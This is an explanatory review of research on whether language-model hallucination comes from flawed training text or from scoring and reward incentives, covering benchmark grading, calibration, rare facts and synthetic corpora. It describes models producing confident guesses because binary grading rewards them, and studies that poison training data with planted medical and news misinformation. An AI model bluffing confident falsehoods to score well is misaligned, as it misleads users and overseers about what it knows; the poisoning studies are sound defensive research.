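# Is hallucination a data quality problem or an incentive problem in training?

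## What hallucination is and what the two explanations claim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, at each step estimating which tokens are likely to come next. Much of what they produce is correct, but some of it is false and reads just as smoothly and confidently. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, and they disagree about the cause. One explanation is that hallucinations come from flaws in the text models learn from. The other is that they come from the objectives and tests developers use, which often give a confident guess a better score than "I don't know". Which explanation developers accept will determine whether they spend money on better text or change how they score models.

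### What counts as a hallucination

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "hallucination" to psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Researchers on text generation borrowed it for output that was nonsensical or strayed from a source text. With chatbots, the meaning shifted towards factual error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. This definition excludes gibberish, which nobody would believe, and wrong answers that admit uncertainty ("possibly 1952, but I am not sure").

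A typical case comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The model could have abstained, that is, declined to give a specific answer.

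Researchers apply the definition loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered its survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four said that their own work had done so. The loose definition affects results because a study that counts "I am not sure, but maybe" as a hallucination will find no benefit in teaching a model to hedge.

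An imitative falsehood is a false statement that a model repeats because its training text contains it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb, a claim that many web pages make. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test that measures such errors, describes them as unlikely to disappear as models grow. An imitative falsehood can be as confident and plausible as an invented birthday, but its source is known. The dispute is mainly about errors that the model invented rather than copied.

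*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines hallucination more sharply, so that a false answer that agrees with the training data is not a hallucination. If a model's training text ends in September 2023 and a user asks at the end of 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, "Tokyo, 2021" is out of date but faithful to what the model learned. This definition decides part of the argument in advance, because a falsehood copied from bad training text can never count as a hallucination.

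Errors of reasoning are another kind. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Missing facts explain neither error, and Kalai and colleagues attribute letter-counting errors to models processing tokens rather than letters. A model can also contradict a document the user supplied, for instance by placing the source of the Nile in a mountain range when the document names the Great Lakes region. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination. They call a false claim about the wider world, with no document to check it against, an extrinsic hallucination. The two explanations mainly disagree about extrinsic hallucinations.

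"Confabulation" has a less consistent meaning. Some authors use it as a synonym for hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that the answer to the same question changes between runs. Its example is a model that names the target of a cancer drug correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Kim and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, an error that persists under every rewording of the question and every setting they try. They would call the cancer drug error a "semantic illusion", their term for an error that some equivalent wording corrects.

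### How a model learns, and where it could learn to guess

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next word of a very large body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum of log P(next word | preceding words) over the whole text. This rewards the model for giving high probability to the word the author wrote, whether or not the resulting statement is true. After "She was born on", the author nearly always wrote a date, so a model with no information about the person still does best by spreading its probability over plausible dates. When it generates text, it picks one of them. The model could learn to abstain at this stage only from text in which people say they don't know something, which is rare in encyclopaedias and news reports.

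Every later stage belongs to post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers written by people or other models, and so learns to respond to a question instead of continuing it. Including "I don't know" among the example answers could teach the model to abstain, but Huang and colleagues observe that traditional fine-tuning makes it complete every response. The writer of an example also cannot see what the model has learned, so the example may give an answer that is new to the model, or "I don't know" for a question the model could have answered.

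*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, which treats a curated answer as the target, from preference training, which treats a ranking of candidate answers as the target. In the best-known version of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less computation because it skips the second model. The language model learns to give assured and detailed answers if raters like them, and to be cautious about guessing if raters mark down bluffing.

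In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. RLHF is one form. Another, now common for mathematics and programming, checks answers automatically. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing automatic checks because every task in the training set had an unambiguous test of correctness, which avoided the noise of a learned judge. Such a check usually rewards only correct answers, so a model can earn a reward by guessing but not by abstaining. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, adds that reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts that a model already makes. A model that never produces "I don't know" during this stage will therefore not learn to say it from rewards alone.

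### Measuring guesses and abstentions

Suppose two hypothetical models, Cautious and Bold, take a test of 100 factual questions. Cautious answers 45 correctly and 15 wrongly, and abstains on the other 40. Bold never abstains, and answers 45 correctly and 55 wrongly. Both have an accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) of 45%, so a ranking by accuracy shows a tie. But the error rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly) is 15% for Cautious and 55% for Bold, nearly four times as high.

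If Cautious instead guesses on the 40 questions it left unanswered, with a one-in-ten chance of being right on each, it will on average get four more right and 36 more wrong. Its accuracy then rises to 49% and its error rate to 51%, and it overtakes Bold in the ranking.

Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly but only 26% incorrectly, because it abstained on 52%. Newer models do not always abstain more, however. Anthropic reports that, without reference material, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score.

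A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are right. Suppose that Cautious gives 90% confidence to 30 of its 60 answers, of which 27 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 30, of which 18 are right. It is then perfectly calibrated. It would also be calibrated if it gave 75% confidence to all 60 answers, since 45 of them are right, but its confidence would then not help anyone find the 15 errors. In this second case it lacks what *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Even in the first case, withholding the 30 less confident answers would avoid 12 errors but lose 18 correct answers, a loss known as over-abstention.

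### What "data quality" and "incentive" can mean

Taken literally, bad data means false statements in the training text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls the quality of training data "a primary source of hallucinations", partly because training pushes a model to imitate and memorise the text, including its errors.

Data quality also includes coverage, because training text can be entirely true and still contain too little about a subject. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model asked what causes the inherited disease phenylketonuria named the haemoglobin gene instead of the PAH gene. Specialised facts like this appear too rarely for a model to memorise them reliably. Facts that postdate the training text, or that are found only in copyrighted books, may not appear at all.

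"Data quality problem" can also refer to a mismatch between the example answers used in fine-tuning and what the model learned in pretraining. If a correct answer contains a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining, fine-tuning on it still trains the model to assert something it has no basis for. Huang and colleagues cite experiments that link learning new facts during fine-tuning to more hallucination afterwards.

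"Incentive" can also mean several things. It can mean the next-word objective, which Kalai and colleagues argue, with a mathematical proof, creates pressure towards hallucination even when the training text contains no errors. It can mean the rewards in post-training, whether from a judge that favours confident answers or from an automatic check that gives no credit for abstaining. Or it can mean the tests developers use to choose between finished models. Most of these tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They have their effect through developers' choices. A developer who compares two versions by accuracy will keep the one that guesses, and will tend to reject a technique that reduces errors if it also loses a few correct answers.

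The two explanations overlap. Kalai and colleagues' estimate of how often a base model must hallucinate depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text, which is a property of the data. Someone who blames rare facts and someone who blames the next-word objective may therefore be describing the same error. The explanations differ more clearly in which remedies they predict will work.

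| Where the fault lies | If developers clean the text | If developers change the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| False statements in the text | Hallucination falls roughly in step with the falsehoods removed | Little changes, because the model holds its false claims with confidence |
| Missing or rare facts | Deleting errors does little; adding the missing facts helps, for those facts | The gaps remain, but the model may learn to abstain on them |
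| Example answers beyond the model's knowledge | Cleaner pretraining text does little; better-matched examples help | Later rewards help if they outweigh the habit |
| Next-word objective | Base models still invent rare facts | Base models stay the same; any repair must come in post-training |
| Post-training rewards | Guessing continues | Retrained models make fewer errors and abstain more |
| Tests that guide developers' choices | Guessing continues | Existing models stay the same; later ones guess less |

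### A third view, and where the explanations part

Both explanations assume that a model has some usable signal of what it knows. Yona and colleagues offer a third view, conjecturing that models may be unable to tell their correct answers from their errors, even when their confidence is calibrated on average. If so, better training text will add facts without making the model more aware of where its knowledge stops, and penalties for errors will suppress many correct answers along with the wrong ones, as happened to Cautious above. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI, goes further and attributes hallucination to a lack of metacognition, the ability to distinguish what one knows from what one does not. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains that language models "lack metacognition entirely". That is a much stronger claim than the one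 made by Yona and colleagues, who think that a model can detect its own uncertainty and should express it in words, even if it cannot always detect its errors.

Four questions divide these positions:

- Would error-free text be enough? If it would, the most literal version of the data explanation is right and the scoring is a side issue.
- Can models tell what they do not know? Changed incentives can produce well-placed abstentions only if they can. The rewording test of Kim and colleagues bears on a related point: when another wording draws out the right answer, the fact was not missing from the model, so thin text cannot be the whole cause of that error.
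- Does post-training teach guessing? A comparison of the same model before and after this stage can show whether its confidence drifts away from its accuracy, or whether the fault was already there in the base model.
- Do changed rewards work? Fewer errors on the training questions would not settle this. The model would also have to abstain in the right places on unfamiliar subjects, and keep most of the correct answers that it gave before.

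## The case that training text is to blame

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, plainly blames the training data. On 20 June 2025 he complained of "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data" (Ngo, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, he planned to have Grok rewrite the whole record of human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and to have xAI retrain the model on the result.

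The plan's two halves address two faults in training text, thin coverage and false statements. Researchers have good evidence that both cause hallucination, but deleting errors helps only with false statements.

### False statements in the text

Next-word training gives a false sentence the same weight as a true one. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, derive a minimum hallucination rate from this. If a share η of the training examples is false, they argue, the expected rate is at least

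η × (1 − O(√(d/n))),

where d is the model's capacity and n the number of examples. The correction on the right shrinks as n grows, so with unlimited text the minimum is η itself: if 5% of the text is false, at least 5% of the answers will be. This is a reasonable description of a model that repeats each claim as often as it appears. But a model that always gives the most probable answer can do better, because true statements on most subjects outnumber false ones. It will go wrong mainly where the false version is the common one.

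*TruthfulQA* tests models on questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 of them, in 38 categories including health and law. They tried the first batch on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and kept the 437 questions that it did not consistently get right. They then wrote another 380 without this check. An answer passed if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, passed on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

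Larger models were generally less truthful. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. A larger model is better at predicting its training text, including the superstitions in it, so larger models would be less truthful if they were copying that text.

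Larger models might also have done worse because the questions' wording happened to confuse them. To check, the researchers changed one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these new questions. Rephrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. Most of the errors therefore seem to be misconceptions copied from the training text.

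The scores are out of date, since the main results cover models from 2021 or earlier. Slightly later systems such as InstructGPT did better, though still much worse than the human participant.

*TruthfulQA* also weakens the case for blaming the text alone. It describes imitative falsehoods as answers that the training objective gives the model an incentive to produce, and it recommends training on objectives other than imitating web text. On this view, the objective rewards the model for repeating superstitions found in the text. Changing the prompt without changing the training text also affected how truthful GPT-3 was, but the prompts reduced falsehoods mainly by making its answers less committal. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not change, and was only 21% even for the most truthful version.

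A stricter test would compare models whose training text differs only in whether certain statements are true. Two recent experiments do this on a small scale, by continuing the pretraining of finished models on text the researchers control. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) took 52 stable facts and paired each with a plausible false version, such as 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on different mixtures of the true and false versions. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% of the time when half were false, and over 55% of the time when at least 90% were false.

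Contradictory text mostly made the models switch from the true answer to the false one, without making them noticeably more hesitant. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout. The rates of false answers were lower than the shares of false text, probably because the models had already learned the true versions in their original pretraining.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used eight newer and larger models, with up to 48 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). The training texts came in pairs that differed only in whether certain statements named the right capital city. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital on 95.8 to 100% of direct questions. The damage was much smaller when the models had to use the fact indirectly. In a game where a fixed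 rule picked a capital based on the model's yes-or-no answers, training on the false statements caused the false capital to be picked only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often.

Their second experiment used a real rumour. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in the Australian state of New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, and charged 24 over allegedly deliberate fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on text in which the misleading posts made up less than 2%, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of its 36 answers, including 13 to prompts that never mentioned arson. Such claims appeared in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected versions of the same posts, and in 1 after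 training on neutral text.

This is close to a direct test of cleaning the training text, and the cleaning worked. The size of the benefit is uncertain because three runs on the false posts varied widely, producing 5, 2 and 8 assertions out of 12.

False statements make up a small part of an ordinary pretraining corpus, but they may be enough to cause errors on a subject that few documents cover. In *Nature Medicine* (2025), Alber, Oermann and colleagues simulated an attack that plants medical misinformation in the Pile, a popular training corpus. Altering 0.001% of the training data led to a "significantly greater risk" of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. Few honest documents discuss that idea, so few would contradict it. NYU Langone's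 account doesn't give the size of the increase in risk, so the study is better evidence that small amounts of misinformation can matter than of how much they matter.

### How many hallucinations are in the text already?

These experiments show that false text can cause false answers, but not how many everyday hallucinations arise that way. To investigate that question, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected errors that models had made and searched training corpora for them. Eight models sometimes wrote code that tried to load software packages that do not exist in the official Python index. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the invented names appeared in the corpora.

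Most of the text containing these names was probably not false, which weakens its apparent support for the data explanation. Ravichander and colleagues read documents containing some of the names and found, for instance, modules private to one programmer's project, packages that no longer exist, and functions that belong to other packages. The names made sense in those documents, but the models used them in the wrong context. A filter for false statements would have kept these documents. The upper figures are also less certain than the lowest. Only OLMo, an open model, has public training data, and 28 of its 73 invented names (38%) appeared there. For the other models, the researchers had to search public corpora that may differ from the real training text.

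Other errors are even harder to explain as copying. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the corpus often contained the right one. When models described meetings between historical figures who could never have met, the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

The example answers used in fine-tuning can also mislead a model. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether hallucination comes from datasets or models in chatbots that converse about a supplied passage. These chatbots learn from conversations between people, one of whom has the passage. Two linguists read 200 of that person's replies from the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset and found that 62% contained something the passage did not support. Crowd workers who read 4,000 replies put the figure at 74.4%. Two other datasets gave similar results.

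An unsupported reply is not necessarily false. About half of the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were opinions, feelings or personal experiences, and some of the rest were presumably true. Most would not count as hallucinations in the sense of confident falsehoods, but they still give a model examples of going beyond the source.

The chatbots usually gave unsupported replies more often than the people did. After fine-tuning on Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did so 81.2% of the time. A variant of GPT-2 called CTRL, which uses special tokens to steer replies towards the passage, reduced this to 36%, well below the human rate. But this made its conversation stilted, as 42% of its replies stuck to the passage but did not fit the exchange. Dziri and colleagues concluded that both datasets and models were at fault. The models are now very old, but the comparison is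 still useful because the training method made a large difference while the conversations stayed the same.

### Facts that appear too rarely

Sparse coverage of a fact in the training text explains invented facts better than false text does. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a fact depends on the number of training documents that mention it. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

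People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained a second model on the remainder. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It did only slightly worse on those that had few, because the first model already did badly on them. The documents themselves therefore probably cause the difference in accuracy.

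Abstaining lowers a model's accuracy just as a wrong answer does, so low accuracy is not quite the same as hallucination. In these tests, each prompt began with several answered questions, which encouraged the model to answer too. Sparse training text explains why the model lacked the fact, but not, by itself, why it answered anyway. OpenAI's researchers define the link between sparse text and error more precisely using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

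Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the BLOOM results that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. Later work suggests that the main obstacle is too little repetition of those facts in training, rather than model size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of made-up people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. Because they had generated the facts, they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, it stored about 1. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. By this reckoning, even a modest model has room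 for most rare facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li then tested how low-quality text affects this learning. They filled seven-eighths of the training text with "junk", mostly biographies of 100 million other made-up people who each appeared too rarely for the model to memorize. They compared how much the model learned from the useful eighth with how much it learned from 100 exposures to useful text without any junk.

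| The other seven-eighths of the text | Exposures to each useful fact | Reduction in useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| Facts too rare to learn | 100 | 20-fold |
| Facts too rare to learn | 300 | 3-fold |
| Facts too rare to learn | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| Facts too rare to learn | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Facts too rare to learn, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
| Facts too rare to learn, with a marker on the useful text | 300 | None |
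| A few facts repeated very often | 100 | None |

This junk slowed the model's learning of useful facts because it was full of detail that the model could not retain, even though none of it was false. "Low quality" here therefore has nothing to do with truth. A page of accurate serial numbers could damage a model's knowledge of other subjects more than a page that repeats one familiar myth.

The mix of common and rare facts matters too. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) also trained models on made-up biographies. The models first learned how common each employer or birthplace was, then went through a long period before learning anything about individuals. This period grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the text. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the models then learned about the rest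 more slowly. Varying the mix during training gave better results than any fixed mix they tried.

Models trained with a typical amount of computing power still hallucinate even when their training data contains every answer. For *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) built a corpus from a database of facts and looked only at questions whose correct answer appeared word for word in it. Reducing the hallucination rate on this training data to 5% required a model about ten times larger than the size usually considered the best use of computing power. The hallucinations that remained in larger models were also harder to detect.

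### What cleaning has achieved

Developers clean text mainly by filtering out poor documents, removing duplicates, and replacing web text with new text. The results above give reasons to expect filtering to help. It can remove a rumour before a model learns it, as correcting the bushfire posts did, and it can remove details a model can't learn so that the model learns more from the rest.

Filtering the text before training also seems better than correcting the model afterwards. Tian and Rizoiu found that later training on true statements restored the right answers to direct questions but did not repair the decisions that depended on those answers.

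Developers can't easily tell whether cleaning has worked, because a good score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that the training text was accurate. Standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the models that Alber, Oermann and colleagues had corrupted. Tian and Rizoiu saw the same with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model that had learned false capitals scored only 0.31 percentage points lower than one that had learned true ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

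Deduplication may even do harm, because it removes the repetition through which models learn facts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that hallucination fell by up to 40%, without any loss of accuracy, when researchers repeated a small part of the training examples during fine-tuning and used a mix of text with fewer rare facts. The repetition clearly reduced hallucination in six of the eight set-ups they tested.

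The wording of the repetitions also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when each biography appears in only one fixed wording, a model memorises it but can answer almost no questions about it. If the same is true of real corpora, removing exact copies should do little harm to a model's ability to answer questions, while discarding documents that state the same facts in different words would do more.

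Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to build a better corpus instead of filtering a poor one. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes the training text of phi-1.5, which included about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text in the style of textbooks, developed from 20,000 carefully chosen topics. The only part not written by a model was 6 billion tokens of filtered code. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the same emphasis on quality, but on a mix of synthetic text and other sources. Phi-4 did better on science and mathematics questions than GPT-4, the OpenAI model from which earlier Phi models had largely learned.

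These gains are real, but they are mostly in reasoning and technical subjects, and such scores are a poor guide to how often a model invents rare facts. Textbooks explain what many readers need to know and omit details such as most people's birthdays. A corpus in this style should contain fewer popular myths than the web, but also fewer rare facts, so it may reduce imitative falsehoods while leaving the model more to guess.

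Another weakness of synthetic text is that the model that writes or corrects it can hallucinate. Mohsin and colleagues warn that if a later model trains on the result as though it were true, the error becomes entrenched and harder to remove. Musk's plan has the same weakness, because Grok would have to identify its own errors to delete them from the record.

Another proposal is to keep bad text in the training data but label it. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) argues for training on falsehoods, each with a label and a correction beside it, so that a model learns what makes a claim false. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with markers lends this some indirect support. They put a special token in front of the useful text, like adding "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and this recovered most of the knowledge lost to junk text. The model learned to favor the marked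 text without being instructed to. But the junk was uninformative rather than false, so the result does not show that a model would learn to treat labelled falsehoods as false.

Truth may not be the only standard for fine-tuning text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares human-written documents with model-generated ones, after various filters have removed incorrect claims. Its main result, stated in its subtitle, is that "Models' Internal Beliefs Can Improve Factuality". This fits the concern about example answers that go beyond what a model learned in pretraining.

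### When the fact is absent

The main objection to cleaning training text as a cure for hallucination is that removing errors doesn't supply missing facts. If xAI deleted every error from its corpus and a user asked Grok about someone the corpus never mentions, the model would still have no fact to copy and usually nothing to indicate that one was missing.

Zucchet and colleagues found the problem even in models trained on text that contained no falsehoods. Early in training, the models had learned only how common each birthplace or employer was, and their predictions about any individual were suitably uncertain. Learning facts about particular people then made the models overconfident in their predictions about people who were not in the text.

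*HALoGEN* shows that models can respond very differently to questions about information missing from their training text. Ravichander and colleagues asked 14 models about 1,500 imaginary meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. OLMo answered as if the meeting had happened 66% of the time and the smaller of two RedPajama models 63%, while GPT-4 almost never did. Meta's Llama 2 did so 27% of the time in its medium size, but almost never in its small and large sizes. No corpus could have supplied facts about these meetings, because they never happened. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that some models refused because their developers had put more work into post-training.

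Adding more web text would probably not fill the gaps that the data explanation blames for hallucination. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large corpora and found that mostly the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another collection of web pages would therefore mostly add documents about facts that are already well covered. Adding facts later through fine-tuning is risky because training a model on new people can quickly corrupt what it has stored about the old ones, as Zucchet and colleagues found.

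Letting a model search for documents when it answers is more promising. Kandpal and colleagues found that this reduces the model's dependence on the training text, provided the search finds something relevant. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that the model should express its uncertainty when no relevant document exists.

Developers could also try to teach models to admit when they don't know something by adding example answers that say "I don't know" to the training data. Such examples don't correct errors or supply missing facts, so including them would make the data explanation much broader than Musk's version.

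## The case that scoring and rewards are to blame

Teaching a model to say "I don't know" often lowers its test score. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang base the incentive explanation on this fact. They presented it in a September 2025 preprint from OpenAI, where three of them worked, and again in *Nature* in April 2026.

According to the preprint, next-word training leaves a base model with a tendency to invent rare facts. Post-training should remove this tendency, but it removes only part of it because developers judge the results with tests that reward guessing. The preprint compares models to students who bluff in exams, though students also learn outside school that a confident mistake can embarrass them, while models are evaluated mostly with exam-like tests.

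### Why guessing beats abstaining

The formal part of the argument is a short proof that under binary grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes:

1. Take a question with a finite list of plausible responses, some of them abstentions. The grader gives 1 to at least one specific answer and 0 to every abstention.
2. The test-taker does not know which answer earns the point, but gives each possibility some probability. The expected score of a specific answer is the probability that it is correct.
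3. The expected score of an abstention is 0.
4. Some specific answer must be correct, so the probabilities of the specific answers add up to at least 1. If there are n of them, the most probable has at least a 1/n chance of being correct.
5. That answer therefore has a higher expected score than any abstention.

The proof does not depend on how a model works. According to the OpenAI preprint, it applies equally to a model that can search the web, because guessing still carries no penalty when the search fails.

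The advantage of guessing varies greatly, however. A blind guess earns an average of 1/4 of a point on a question with four options but only 1/365 of a point on a birthday, so a model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays would gain about three points and make about 997 errors. Binary grading therefore gives a model a strong reason to guess when it partly knows the answer, but a very weak one when it knows nothing. Such grading fails to discourage invented birthdays mainly because wrong answers lose no points.

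The proof also assumes that the test-taker maximises its score. Whether a language model behaves this way depends on how developers train and select it.

### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each use their own questions. Together, the four leaderboards use ten tests.

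| Test | Task | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as a word limit | Automatic check | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Rating by a language model | Partial |
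| BBH | 23 hard tasks from a larger collection | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | The repair passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |

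Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading. The exception, WildBench, may not reward abstention either. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The survey covers only ten tests, and some of them have little to do with factual recall. IFEval, for example, sets tasks like writing a summary without commas, for which "I don't know" would not be a sensible answer. The survey is more convincing as a description of the scores that developers advertise. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on all three.

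Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination. A model could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time.

They also doubt that another hallucination test would help. They contrast hallucination with a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which a developer can correct with a single test because dropping the word hardly affects the other scores. A model that stops guessing, however, can score lower on most tests in the table.

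### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Developers often quote only the accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI used it to compare o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, and the table shows how a small penalty for each error changes that comparison. Scores are per 100 questions. The first two rows use figures OpenAI published in 2025, and the last two come from a new run that Kalai and colleagues reported in *Nature*.

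| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if each error costs 0.05 | Score if each error costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (2025 figures) | 22 | 26 | 52 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| o4-mini (2025 figures) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 20.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5-mini (new run) | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| o4-mini (new run) | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 16.8 | 12.9 |

o4-mini is more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini in both the 2025 figures and the new run. In the 2025 figures it has two more correct answers and 49 more errors, so the models tie if the scoring deducts 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04, for each error. A penalty of 0.05 puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. In the new run the accuracy gap is wider and the models tie at about 0.08, so the same penalty leaves o4-mini ahead. On both sets of figures, anyone who thinks a confident error does at least a tenth as much harm as a correct answer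 does good should prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

GPT-5-mini was also abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly. When the researchers instructed it to make a best guess because errors carried no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini under the same instruction. Much of the original difference in accuracy therefore came from how often each model guessed.

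### From a test score to a model's behaviour

Test scores can affect a model only by influencing how developers set rewards, choose data and methods, and decide which model to release.

The effect of rewards has the best evidence. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) varied the reward for a small Qwen2.5 model that solved about 70% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. Answering every problem then earns 0.701 − 0.299λ on average, which is more than the 0 for abstaining when λ is below about 2.34.

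After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% of new problems in one run and 3% in another, compared with 2% before training. With four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

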